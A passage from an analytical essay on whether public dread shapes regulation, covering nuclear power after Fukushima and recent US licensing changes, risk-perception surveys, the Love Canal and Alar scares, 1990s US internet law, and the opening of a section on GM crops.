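Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) had offered an explanation for such differences by comparing anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. The centralised French state gave protesters few ways to interfere, while American and German opponents could use courts and state governments to delay projects for years.

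Japan had the most reason to be afraid, and all its reactors were out of service by May 2012. It replaced a regulator that had been too close to the industry, and in 2013 it adopted tougher standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and backup power, the weaknesses the accident had exposed. To restart a reactor, owners needed the new regulator's approval and, in practice, the consent of local governments. By the end of 2024, 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident were back in use. A government plan to abandon nuclear power by the 2030s lapsed after the next election.

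South Korea set up an independent nuclear safety commission in 2011 and kept building reactors. But President Moon Jae-in, who took office in 2017, planned a gradual phase-out of nuclear power. When he asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to finish two partly built reactors, about 60 per cent said yes after studying the question. His successor dropped the phase-out in 2022.

This test is rough because it lacks comparable surveys of dread in all four countries. But Germans were probably no more frightened by Fukushima than the Japanese were, and yet only Germany permanently closed its nuclear industry. Fear seems to have had lasting effects on the law where a political party was ready to use it.

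### Looser rules, 1989 to 2026

In 1989, a year after Harris found 61 per cent of Americans opposed to nuclear power, the NRC made licensing easier, which the strong claim would not lead us to expect. Until then a company needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it, which gave opponents a second chance to object after the company had spent the money. The new rules allowed a single licence for both, and Congress endorsed this change in 1992.

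Support in later polls does not closely follow the accidents either. Gallup found that 57 per cent of Americans favoured nuclear power both just before Fukushima and a year after it. Support fell to 44 per cent in 2016, when energy was cheap, and recovered to 61 per cent by 2025. These polls do not measure dread, though, and people who still fear nuclear power may support it because they want the electricity.

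Congress began the latest loosening of nuclear regulation in 2019, when it told the NRC to write a new licensing system for advanced reactors. Electricity use had barely grown for a decade, and Gallup polling found the public evenly split on nuclear power, so neither rising demand nor a collapse in fear explains the law. Reactor developers wanted it, as did politicians of both parties who hoped for low-carbon power or worried about competition from Russia and China. The NRC published the new system, called Part 53, in March 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

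The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 went further, cutting fees for companies developing advanced reactors and requiring the NRC to regulate without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. The Senate passed it 88 to 2. By then utilities were forecasting rapid growth in electricity demand, much of it from data centres.

In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One of them, Executive Order 14300, called for American capacity to grow from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050 and told the NRC to rewrite its regulations. In April 2026 the NRC loosened its requirements for public hearings (NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026)). In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) says this might be the most consequential in a generation. An October rule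 lets companies reuse safety evidence from reactors that the Energy or War Department has already authorised. Hale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) calls it the first major change to reactor regulations completed under Executive Order 14300. In November the NRC narrowed the work of its independent safety advisers to new designs and important safety questions (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)).

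The order also directed the NRC to reconsider the LNT model and ALARA, on the grounds that the model lacked a "sound scientific basis", the American Institute of Physics reported. In 2021 the NRC had rejected petitions to abandon the model and defended ALARA as requiring only reasonable precautions. In July 2026 it proposed to keep the model, because it could find no accepted replacement, but to remove ALARA. It said operators and inspectors had come to treat any possible reduction in dose as compulsory, even when the benefit was tiny. Instead of ALARA, the NRC would require more protection as doses rise.

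The NRC (2026) said the existing dose limits would stay, although the proposal would let companies apply for higher dose limits for the public in particular cases. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the agency confirmed the science but dropped the protection based on it. Pappas's *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (2026) warns that people living near nuclear sites could receive higher doses than they do now. The NRC expects to issue the final rule in February 2027.

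The agency estimates that the change would save the whole industry about $9.5 million a year, not counting savings it could not quantify. A single reactor costs billions, so the ALARA rule is probably not what made American reactors so expensive.

The NRC justified acting urgently by citing the national energy emergency that Trump had declared in 2025 and global competition in technologies that use a lot of energy, such as artificial intelligence. It did not mention public opinion, but this omission proves little, since an agency is unlikely to announce that it is relaxing a safety rule because people are less afraid. Polls are better evidence of whether public opinion mattered. Gallup had found 62 per cent support for nuclear power in 2010, slightly more than in 2025, and no comparable loosening followed. The differences in 2025 were higher demand for power and a president who wanted to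 meet it with reactors. Weaker opposition probably made the new rules safer for politicians to support, but they had that advantage in 2010 too.

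## How researchers measured dread and explained its political effect, since 1978

Nuclear power's reputation as the most dreaded technology comes largely from surveys that psychologists began in the 1970s. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked Oregon members of the League of Women Voters and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, handguns, vaccinations and nuclear power.

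### The psychometric method

In the psychometric method, people rate many hazards on numerical scales and researchers look for patterns in the averages. In *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study with few changes. One group ranked the 30 items by the risk of dying from them, then gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky got 20. Another group scored the items' benefits to society in the same way.

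Everyone then judged whether each risk was acceptable and, if it was too high, how many times safer the item would have to be. Finally, they rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine scales. These are some of the average ratings from the repeat study.

| Scale | Meaning of a 7 | Nuclear power | X-rays | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Involuntary | 5.1 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Timing of harm | Delayed | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
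| Known to those at risk | Not known | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Known to science | Not known | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Control | Controllable | 2.2 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Newness | Old | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Catastrophic potential | Kills many people at once | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Dread | Dreaded at a gut level | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Severity | Certain to be fatal | 5.7 | 3.2 | 5.1 |

Nuclear power and X-rays both involve radiation, but people dreaded nuclear power far more. They dreaded smoking only slightly more than X-rays, although smoking kills hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

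The nine scales overlap. For example, people tend to see voluntary risks as controllable. Factor analysis is a statistical technique for finding a few factors that could account for such overlaps. It gives each scale a loading between −1 and 1 on each factor, which measures how closely the scale follows that factor. Squaring a factor's nine loadings, adding them up and dividing by nine gives the share of the variation that the factor accounts for.

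The psychologists found two main factors. Hazards score high on "unknown risk" if they are new, poorly understood and slow to do harm. They score high on "dread risk" if they are catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level. The dread factor was less clear in 1978, when it mostly reflected whether an accident would be fatal and the psychologists called it "severity". Ratings of gut-level dread correlated about equally with both factors that year.

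### Experts and the public

*Rating the Risks* describes how students, experts and members of a community service organisation called the Active Club also judged the 30 items. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item. The Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts considered it much less risky than any other group did. But the experts considered X-rays, surgery and swimming riskier than the other groups did.

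The psychologists had technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' ratings followed these estimates closely, while lay people's ratings followed them only moderately. Lay people's judgments of risk were closely related to their ratings of dread and of how likely an accident was to be fatal. The experts' judgments were not related to any of the nine scales.

Fear of a disaster explained much of the disagreement about nuclear power. Almost 40 per cent of respondents expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and had put the odds against it at about two million to one in a given year. But that death toll excludes later deaths from cancer, which some respondents may have included.

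In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic reported that the higher a hazard scored on the dread factor, the more people wanted its risks reduced, and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce them. This is some of the best survey evidence for the strong claim, but it covers only the first step, from fear to a demand for rules.

### The repeat study of 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans through an online labour market in August 2013 and excluded eight who had not read the instructions. Despite the different sample, the order of the 30 risks was much the same as in 1978, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean an identical order).

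The same two factors, dread and the unknown, appeared in 2013 as in 1978, but the share of the variation due to dread rose from 21 to 37 per cent, while the share due to the unknown fell from 59 to 47 per cent. The dread factor in 2013 also covered whether a risk was involuntary and uncontrollable. Nuclear power stood out on both factors in 1978. By 2013 it was only tenth on the unknown factor, but it still had the highest average rating for gut-level dread.

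One result casts some doubt on the idea that fear leads to demands for regulation. In 1978 people tended to want larger reductions in the risks they rated higher, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In 2013 the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.25, which could be due to chance. The instructions told participants that an unacceptable risk called for serious action, such as legislation. The result does not directly contradict Slovic's finding, which was about dread rather than perceived risk.

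Averages may have hidden some of the demand for action. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, but people answered on average that they needed to be little or no safer. The study used geometric means, so opposite answers could cancel out. If one person wanted handguns to be four times safer (4) and another would accept them being four times riskier (¼), their average would be √(4 × ¼) = 1, the same as if both were content with the current risk.

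### Objections to the surveys

Fox-Glassman and Weber say that both studies had too few participants for a precise comparison between them. The League members were also a fairly uniform, liberal group. These limits matter more for the finding that people want the most dreaded things strictly regulated than for the finding that nuclear power is dreaded, which has been replicated.

Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed ratings of 90 hazards by 175 people, leaving out six items such as warfare. People rated things that brought them pleasure or economic gain as less dreaded and less risky. Low dread may therefore partly mean that people like a technology. Governments that regulate such technologies lightly may do so because users would object.

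Gregory and Mendelsohn concluded that the number of deaths people expected from a hazard did not explain how much they dreaded it. But when the researchers grouped the answers into three broad levels, dread rose with expected deaths, so the result depended on how they measured the variables. Dread and harm may therefore be more closely related than the popular claim suggests.

The most basic objection is that surveys show what people want, not what governments do. An EPA project in the late 1980s provided some evidence before later researchers compared such ratings with actual regulation. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein 2001) recounts that the public's greatest health concerns included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites, none of which the agency's experts rated as a high concern. The experts gave high ratings to indoor air pollution and radon, which the public ranked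 lowest.

The EPA noted that its policies and spending seemed to follow the public's priorities more than its own. Slovic writes in *The Risk Game* that most of the agency's budget had gone to hazardous waste, mainly because the public saw it as the most serious environmental threat. But the EPA was also carrying out a law on waste sites that Congress had passed in 1980, so its budget is better evidence that fear influences Congress than that officials directly follow opinion polls.

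### From alarm to law

In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2009), Zeckhauser and Sunstein suggest why the public might demand rules out of proportion to the harm. They describe an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 for a 1 per cent chance and $18 for a 99 per cent chance. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. People would pay less than one and a half times as much to avoid a shock that was 99 times as likely.

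Sunstein and Zeckhauser call this probability neglect. In their own experiment, they found that people were willing to pay the same amount to remove a vividly described cancer risk from drinking water even when the risk was ten times higher. Neither experiment involved a political decision, though. As an example of political overreaction, they say that Three Mile Island ended the construction of new American reactors for 30 years, but they overlook that reactor orders had collapsed before the accident.

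Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain how alarm spreads. They compared society to a stereo receiver, which can strengthen or weaken a signal. A scientist, journalist, activist or neighbour hears about a danger and passes the news on, leaving out some details and emphasising others. In response, customers may stop buying a product, house prices may fall, and politicians may face demands for new rules.

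Public concern can even affect experts' risk assessments. In 1984 the EPA assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. According to Kasperson and colleagues, the agency concentrated on contaminated food and groundwater because people were worried about them. The agency knew leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure, but the public heard little about that.

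Kasperson and colleagues called their idea a "fledgling" framework, not a complete theory. It also covers dangers that get too little attention, such as radon and smoking, so it fits both strong and weak public reactions. To test it, researchers would need to predict which reaction will occur. A strong reaction also does not have to produce a law, since regulation is only one of the effects they list.

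Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who later joined the Supreme Court, put more of the blame on government. *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) describes a cycle in which the public misperceives risks, Congress overreacts, and agencies facing uncertain science are too cautious. Breyer thought this made agencies pursue narrow goals too far, choose their priorities almost at random and contradict one another. He cited sewage rules that were meant to save one life every five years but would cause two extra cancer deaths a year by encouraging people to burn the waste.

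Cautious scientific assumptions can exaggerate a risk even when nobody is frightened. If an analyst overestimates the dose of a chemical, its potency and the length of exposure, each by a factor of four, the estimated risk is 64 times too high. Public fear is therefore only one of the causes in Breyer's account. If agencies' priorities are nearly random, surveys of dread should predict them poorly, which is hard to reconcile with the strong claim.

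### Two availability cascades

Kuran and Sunstein count a scare as an availability cascade only if some people's alarm frightens others, not if millions separately reach the same conclusion about a disaster. The two can be hard to tell apart afterwards, because both leave the public frightened.

Their most detailed example is Love Canal in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in an abandoned canal. It covered the waste with soil and sold the site to the local school board for $1. A school and more than 200 houses were then built in the area. The canal overflowed in 1976 after several wet years, and newspapers began to report residents' fears about their health.

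In early 1978 the EPA confirmed that basements near the dump contained low levels of carcinogens, but said the danger was not serious. Lois Gibbs, a housewife who lived nearby, went door to door to organise protests. That August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and advised pregnant women and children under two to leave temporarily. Other residents asked why they should be any safer. Governor Hugh Carey, who was fighting a close election, agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense.

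The alarm returned in 1980, when someone leaked a study that found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Scientists later discredited the study, but the *New York Times* had already put it on the front page. Residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. In polls, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the federal government to find and clean up dangerous waste sites quickly. Congress passed the Superfund law that year, with $1.6 billion for clean-ups over five years.

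Later studies found no unusual pattern of illness among the residents. Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved the waste was a significant danger. That is a reasonable summary of the evidence they cite, but researchers could have missed a modest increase in a rare disease in a neighbourhood this small.

The EPA had been drafting an ambitious law on waste sites before the publicity began in 1978. Kuran and Sunstein think the publicity was crucial to the law's passage, and the polls and dates support them. But the draft fits the weak claim better than the strong one, because officials had already identified the problem and begun to write a solution.

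The other case is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the trees longer. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that one in 4,200 preschool children exposed to Alar would develop cancer from it. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of an apple marked with a skull and crossbones. Schools stopped serving apples, and one caller asked whether apple juice belonged in a toxic waste dump. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months.

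The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000, the latter about a sixtieth of the environmental group's figure. Kuran and Sunstein therefore treat the episode as a costly panic. Negin argues in *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real* that it was not a false alarm. Apple growers sued the broadcaster and lost because they could not prove the programme's statements false, but this did not establish that the statements were true.

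Officials had been worried about Alar for years. The American Council on Science and Health (2009), an advocacy group that considers the evidence against Alar very weak, notes that the EPA announced plans for a special review in 1980. According to HuffPost's *The True Alar Story*, scientific bodies had agreed by the early 1980s that Alar was a "probable human carcinogen". The EPA proposed a ban in 1985 but changed its mind. HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III* reports that on 1 February 1989 the agency announced it would speed up Alar's removal from food. The programme aired later that month.

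Uniroyal, the manufacturer of Alar, agreed to stop selling it in the United States at the request of apple growers. The company apparently also wanted to avoid a legal fight with the EPA. The scare clearly hurt apple sales and may have hastened the withdrawal, but Uniroyal made the decision, and the regulatory process behind it had started long before the broadcast.

### Whether regulators should follow public fear

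Sunstein distinguishes technocrats, who want regulators to follow scientific evidence, from populists, who want them to follow the public. He mostly sides with the technocrats. One of his reasons comes from Slovic's own research, in which people overestimated deaths from tornadoes, botulism and homicide and underestimated deaths from strokes, asthma and diabetes. Laws based on such mistakes could direct money to small dangers when it would save more lives elsewhere.

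Kuran and Sunstein wanted to protect civil servants from sudden public pressure. They also proposed more cost-benefit analysis, scientific review and a government website about risks. Breyer wanted a prestigious, independent agency, staffed by experienced civil servants, to set consistent priorities. Such an agency could resist a panic, but its staff might still fear blame for a disaster, as FDA officials did.

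Slovic argues that experts' figures also contain value judgments. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mining became safer as measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous as measured by deaths per worker. Science alone cannot decide which measure a government should use. The two can move in opposite directions when machinery replaces workers. If 1,000 miners produce a million tons with four deaths, and new machinery later lets 400 miners produce the same amount with two, deaths per ton halve, but a miner's chance of dying rises from four in 1,000 to five in 1,000.

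The same is true of comparing different deaths. Counting every death equally ignores whether the victims chose the risk or benefited from it, and how long they lived in fear. Counting lost years of life gives more weight to the deaths of the young. Slovic thinks more technical analysis won't settle these conflicts and may make them worse where people distrust the experts. He wants the public to help assess risks as well as decide what to do about them.

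This is a good argument for giving extra weight to dreaded or involuntary risks, but a weaker defence of factual mistakes. A parent may reasonably object more to a risk imposed on a child than to one an adult accepts, but that doesn't make Alar's risk one in 4,200. It is also not obvious what value would justify paying nearly as much to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a shock as to avoid a 99 per cent chance.

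Experts make similar mistakes, however. Slovic cites a study in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the researchers gave the chances of dying instead of the equivalent chances of surviving, the share choosing radiation rose from 18 to 44 per cent. The effect was as strong among doctors as among lay people.

*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) challenges Sunstein's plan to give more authority to politically insulated experts. It argues that people's views of the ideal society affect which risks they fear. *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic, 2006) adds that this applies to experts too, and that a democracy cannot dismiss public perceptions as mere errors of reasoning. But *Fear of Democracy* acknowledges that if experts decide by comparing costs and benefits, as Sunstein proposes, a dispute about a chemical or a reactor may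 be less likely to become a contest over whose way of life the law endorses.

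## The early internet, 1995 to 2004

When ordinary Americans began to go online in the mid-1990s, many parents and politicians worried that children would find pornography there, or that adults would use the internet to lure children away from home. The danger was new and seemed hard to control, though the fear was not quite what psychologists call dread, since nobody expected the internet to kill thousands of people at once. By early 1996, Congress had passed a criminal law to address the danger.

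### Senator Exon's bill

James Exon, a Democratic senator from Nebraska, had started trying to restrict online indecency before most of the alarm. In the summer of 1994 he added a provision to a telecommunications bill in committee. It extended the rules for "dial-a-porn" telephone services, which had to keep minors from listening, to almost every online service. Offenders could face a fine of up to $100,000 or two years in prison. Weitzner (1994), in *New indecency rules proposed for all online services*, objected on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, that companies would have to screen everything their customers sent. The bill died that year, and Exon introduced a new version, the Communications Decency Act, on 1 February 1995.

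The Clinton administration, online businesses and civil liberties groups all criticised Exon's proposal, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. Larry Pressler, the Republican who chaired the Senate commerce committee, left it out of his telecommunications bill, but the committee added it anyway, according to Cox (2020), a former Republican congressman who led the House opposition to it. Exon then had a friend download some of the most extreme pictures available. He put printouts in a blue folder and invited other senators to look at them. On 14 June 1995, after a short televised debate, the Senate approved a revised version by 84 votes to 16.

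Voters were more divided than senators. In a poll of 1,000 Americans the following week, 42 per cent favoured federal control of sexual content on computer networks and 48 per cent opposed it. *Time* magazine reported the poll in a cover story that the Congressional Record (1995) reprinted. According to the story, few senators wanted to cast a televised vote that someone might later call pro-pornography. Senators seem to have acted more from fear of blame than in response to public demand, although some opponents of federal control were probably worried about their children too.

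There was some measured harm. The head of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children told *Time* that there had been 10 or 12 "fairly high-profile cases" of someone luring a child online in the past year. By comparison, more than 800,000 American children were reported missing every year. The Justice Department had not asked for a new law, and distributing obscenity or child pornography was already a crime.

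### The Rimm study

The *Time* story appeared on 26 June, 12 days after the Senate vote. It relied on a forthcoming *Georgetown Law Journal* study by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. Rimm had surveyed 917,410 pictures, stories and film clips, mostly from private "adult" bulletin boards that people dialled into by computer. He had also looked at Usenet, a collection of public discussion groups, and reported that 83.5 per cent of the pictures in its image groups were pornographic.

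That morning Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa, who was promoting a bill of his own, told the Senate that 83.5 per cent of 900,000 images "on the Internet" were pornographic. He had combined the percentage from Usenet with the number of items in the whole survey. ClariNews (1995) reported that the bulletin boards made customers prove they were over 18 and pay for each image, so they were a poor guide to what a child might see. The R Street Institute's *The 'cyberporn' scare of 1995, and the early Web's corrective power* reports that Mike Godwin, a lawyer at the EFF, compared the method to surveying adult bookshops in Times Square and applying the results to Barnes & Noble.

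*Time* had printed the numbers for a much less alarming estimate but had not multiplied them. Pornographic image files made up about 3 per cent of Usenet messages, and Usenet made up 11.5 per cent of internet traffic:

0.03 × 0.115 = 0.00345, or about a third of 1 per cent

This figure is probably too low, because a picture generates more traffic than a text message. Rimm put the correct figure at 2.5 per cent, according to Wordyard (1995).

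Other researchers discredited the study within weeks. Philip Elmer-DeWitt, who wrote the cover story, later called it by far the worst of his career. Exon very probably sponsored his bill before seeing Rimm's findings, although Elmer-DeWitt's *Finding Marty Rimm* (2015) suggests he saw them first. Exon had proposed the first version in August 1994, and *Time* first wrote about Rimm that November, according to EFF's *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes*.

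After the cover story, the House of Representatives rejected Exon's approach. Newt Gingrich, the Speaker, called the Senate measure a violation of free speech. On 4 August the House voted 420 to 4 for an alternative by Cox and Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon. Their measure encouraged parents to use filtering software and protected websites from lawsuits.

Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a single telecommunications bill. In December the House side accepted a ban on making "indecent" material available to children. It rejected a narrower ban on material "harmful to children", which online companies had grudgingly agreed to, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Conferees Seek to Ban 'Indecent' Internet Material*. Cox explains that 84 senators had already voted for Exon's measure and would have struggled to justify changing their votes, so the negotiators kept both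 measures.

President Clinton signed the bill on 8 February 1996, although Cox says Clinton objected to the indecency ban and predicted that the courts would reject it. Politicians who expect the courts to reject a ban can support it with little risk, because they avoid seeming lenient on pornography and the internet changes little.

### *Reno v. ACLU*

The Communications Decency Act made it a crime to knowingly send obscene or indecent material to someone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" sexual material online where a minor could see it. A website had a defence if it took reasonable steps to keep children out, such as asking for a credit card. In *The Communications Decency Act*, Exon (1996) compared the offence to letting a child browse in an adult bookshop. He pointed out that the Supreme Court had already accepted indecency rules for radio, television and the telephone.

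The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and others sued, and lower courts blocked the ban within months. On 26 June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down its core in *Reno v. ACLU*. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects indecent speech between adults, though not obscenity. Most people who posted material online had no affordable way to check their readers' ages, so the safest way to obey the law was to post only what was suitable for children. The Court also thought the law's terms were too vague. It said a parent could go to prison for emailing birth control advice to their 17-year-old at college if people in the college town found the advice offensive.

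The justices rejected the comparison with broadcasting because internet users seldom come across such material by accident. They also noted Senator Patrick Leahy's complaint that the Senate had never held a hearing on the measure. *Internet Indecency* (Cohen, 1997) counts the vote as 7 to 2, while most accounts call it unanimous. All nine justices found the law at least partly unconstitutional, but two would have kept the ban for messages the sender knew were going only to minors.

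The ban on sending obscene material survived, as did a section that made it a federal crime to use the internet to entice a minor into illegal sexual activity. That section addressed the best-documented harm of 1995 and attracted far less controversy than the ban on indecency.

### Section 230

The Cox–Wyden measure also survived, as Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, and it became the most important internet rule of the period.

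Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 in response to two court decisions. In 1991 a federal judge in New York held that CompuServe, an online service, was not responsible for a defamatory item it had not reviewed. In May 1995 a New York state judge ruled against its competitor Prodigy, which a brokerage had sued over an anonymous post accusing the brokerage of fraud. The judge treated Prodigy as a publisher because it had rules against offensive posts and tried to enforce them. A company that deleted pornography but missed a libel could therefore be worse off than one that deleted nothing.

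Section 230 removed this problem by stating that a website is not the publisher of what other people post on it. A website can also in good faith take down material it considers objectionable without becoming liable for what it leaves up. It remains responsible for content it helps to create, and the protection does not cover federal crimes. In late 1997 a federal appeals court extended the protection to a company that had left a defamatory post online after the victim complained.

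Cox says that he got the idea for Section 230 from news reports about the Prodigy case and that no company or lobbyist contacted him. If so, client politics does not explain where the law came from. However, he is defending his own law, and online companies were involved in the negotiations over the indecency ban by December 1995. Cox also denies that Congress wanted to protect an infant industry, but Section 230 declares a policy of keeping the internet's free market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", which suggests that hopes of growth were part of the motive.

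The pornography scare probably helped Section 230 pass. The provision gave House members a measure to vote for that promised to protect children without censoring adults. This fits the weak claim, since alarm put the subject on the agenda and Congress wrote a permissive rule that is still in force.

### Laws after *Reno*

On 1 July 1997, five days after the ruling, the White House published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce. It argued that the private sector should lead, that governments should avoid unnecessary restrictions, and that any rules that were needed should be simple and predictable. For pornography, it recommended filters and voluntary ratings rather than censorship. Officials had circulated a draft the previous December, so the Court's decision did not cause the policy.

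After *Reno*, Congress replaced the law with another ban, the Child Online Protection Act of October 1998, although Cox writes that Exon's colleagues made no effort to replace it. The new act applied only to commercial websites and to material "harmful to minors" under 17. The courts blocked it too. In 2004 the Supreme Court agreed that filtering software might protect children at least as well while burdening adults less, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains.

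The same spending bill contained the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission had asked for such a law that June, after finding that 89 per cent of the children's sites it surveyed collected personal information. This was much better evidence than Rimm's, and the law regulated what companies did instead of what adults could publish. The bill also barred states for three years from introducing new taxes on internet access.

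| Law | What it did | Result by the end of 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Communications Decency Act, 1996 | Banned indecent material where minors could see it | Supreme Court struck down this part in 1997 |
| Section 230, 1996 | Shielded websites from liability for users' posts | In force |
| Child Pornography Prevention Act, 1996 | Banned computer-made images that looked like child pornography | Supreme Court struck down this part in 2002 |
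| Child Online Protection Act, 1998 | Banned commercial material harmful to minors | Blocked throughout |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, 1998 | Required parents' consent to collect young children's data | In force |
| Children's Internet Protection Act, 2000 | Required filters in schools and libraries that took certain federal funds | Supreme Court upheld the library rules in 2003 |

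### Technopanics

Adam Thierer, a researcher at the free-market Mercatus Center, uses the 1995 scare as an example of a "technopanic". In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), he defines this as an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology, especially when young people use it. He blames "threat inflation", in which people exaggerate a danger to win support for action. In 2011, for instance, the press and a congressman treated a failed water pump in Illinois as a possible Russian cyberattack. Investigators found that a contractor travelling in Russia had logged in to check the system, and that the pump had broken for an unrelated reason.

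Thierer argues that such scares lead to precautionary rules that stop people from learning by experiment. He would instead rely on education and society's ability to adapt. He claims only that extreme panics end in regulation or censorship, not that every panic produces a law.

He says Rimm's study was instrumental in the debate that led to the Communications Decency Act. The study gave senators a statistic to quote and may have helped keep the issue alive until December. But the Senate had already approved a draft of the Act by a wide margin before the study came out. The House then voted the other way at the height of the scare.

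In another of Thierer's examples, alarm again failed to produce a law. In 2006 politicians warned that sexual predators were using MySpace, then a popular social network, to find children. The House passed a bill, with 410 votes in favour, to restrict access to social networks in schools and libraries, but it died in the Senate. None of the limits on young people's access that Thierer found in state bills became law either. He considers the fear baseless, citing a 2002 study that found only about 115 kidnappings a year in which a stranger took a child far away, the kind parents fear most. That study predates MySpace, though, and would not have counted a teenager who agreed to meet an abuser.

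Thierer's argument is also somewhat circular. He defines a true panic by the effort to demonise and then control a technology, so panics lead to demands for control by definition. The only thing left to test is whether those demands become lasting rules, and in this period they mostly did not.

### Why the rules stayed permissive

Free-speech law best explains why the two indecency bans failed. Congress passed both, and without the First Amendment the United States would have had criminal penalties for a great deal of ordinary online speech. The strong claim therefore holds up better for the laws legislatures pass than for the rules people end up living under. Even so, Exon took much of his text from the telephone law and had proposed it before the scare.

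Hopes of growth probably mattered more than the courts when Congress adopted Section 230 and the White House favoured self-regulation. The courts did not force either decision. Clinton signed the 1996 law at a ceremony celebrating the "information superhighway", and Cox notes that nobody there mentioned Exon's measure by name.

Industry influence is clearest in copyright. Record companies and film studios lobbied for stronger protection online, while online services lobbied for limits on their liability. Under the law Congress passed in 1998, websites could lose their protection from copyright damages if they did not promptly remove pirated material after a complaint. Websites therefore had a stronger legal reason to remove a pirated song than a libelous post, even though few parents were afraid of music piracy.

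Comparison with other countries gives a rough test of how much the First Amendment mattered. In 2000 the European Union, whose members generally allow more restrictions on speech, also protected companies that host other people's material, but only if they removed illegal content promptly once they knew about it. Australia went further and, from 2000, let its broadcasting regulator order Australian hosts to take down certain pornography. There are no comparable surveys of how frightened people were in each place. But Europe's choice suggests that governments had reasons to regulate internet companies lightly even where the courts would have let them be stricter. Australia's suggests that American politicians could have kept tighter rules on pornography if the Constitution had allowed it.

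## Genetically modified crops in Europe and the United States, 1990 to 2026

Genetically modified (GM) crops are the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether fear drives regulation. From 1996 companies offered the same few crops in the United States and Europe, mainly soya beans that survive a weedkiller and maize that makes its own insecticide. American farmers soon planted them on tens of millions of hectares, while the European Union (EU) stopped approving them for several years.

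Documented harm cannot explain the difference, because there was little of it in either Europe or the United States. Miller cites a 2016 review by the US National Academies, which found no sign that GM foods were riskier to human health than conventional foods. Heavy spraying of weedkiller-tolerant crops has led to resistant weeds, which are a problem for farmers, but this happened mostly in the Americas and after the rules had diverged.

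### Process and product

European law regulates a plant according to how it was bred. A directive that the member states adopted in April 1990 required officials to assess the risk and give consent before anyone released or sold an organism whose genes had been altered in a way that does not occur naturally. The directive exempted mutagenesis, in which breeders use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations. A company could therefore sell a sunflower that tolerated a weedkiller because of a random mutation as it would any other new variety, but it needed special approval for a soya bean that did so because of an inserted gene, and other member states' governments could object.

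American regulators judge a product mainly by its characteristics, in line with the 1986 framework that put existing agencies in charge of biotechnology. In 1992 the FDA announced that it would treat food from a GM plant like other food unless the plant contained something new, such as an allergen. Companies could consult the agency before selling the food but did not have to.

Most GM crops in the United States also needed some federal clearance before farmers could grow them freely. The Department of Agriculture reviewed most GM plants because their makers had used DNA from a plant pest, and the EPA reviewed those that made insecticides. But the American reviews covered narrower questions than the European ones, and no elected politician voted on the decisions.

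### The directive of 1990

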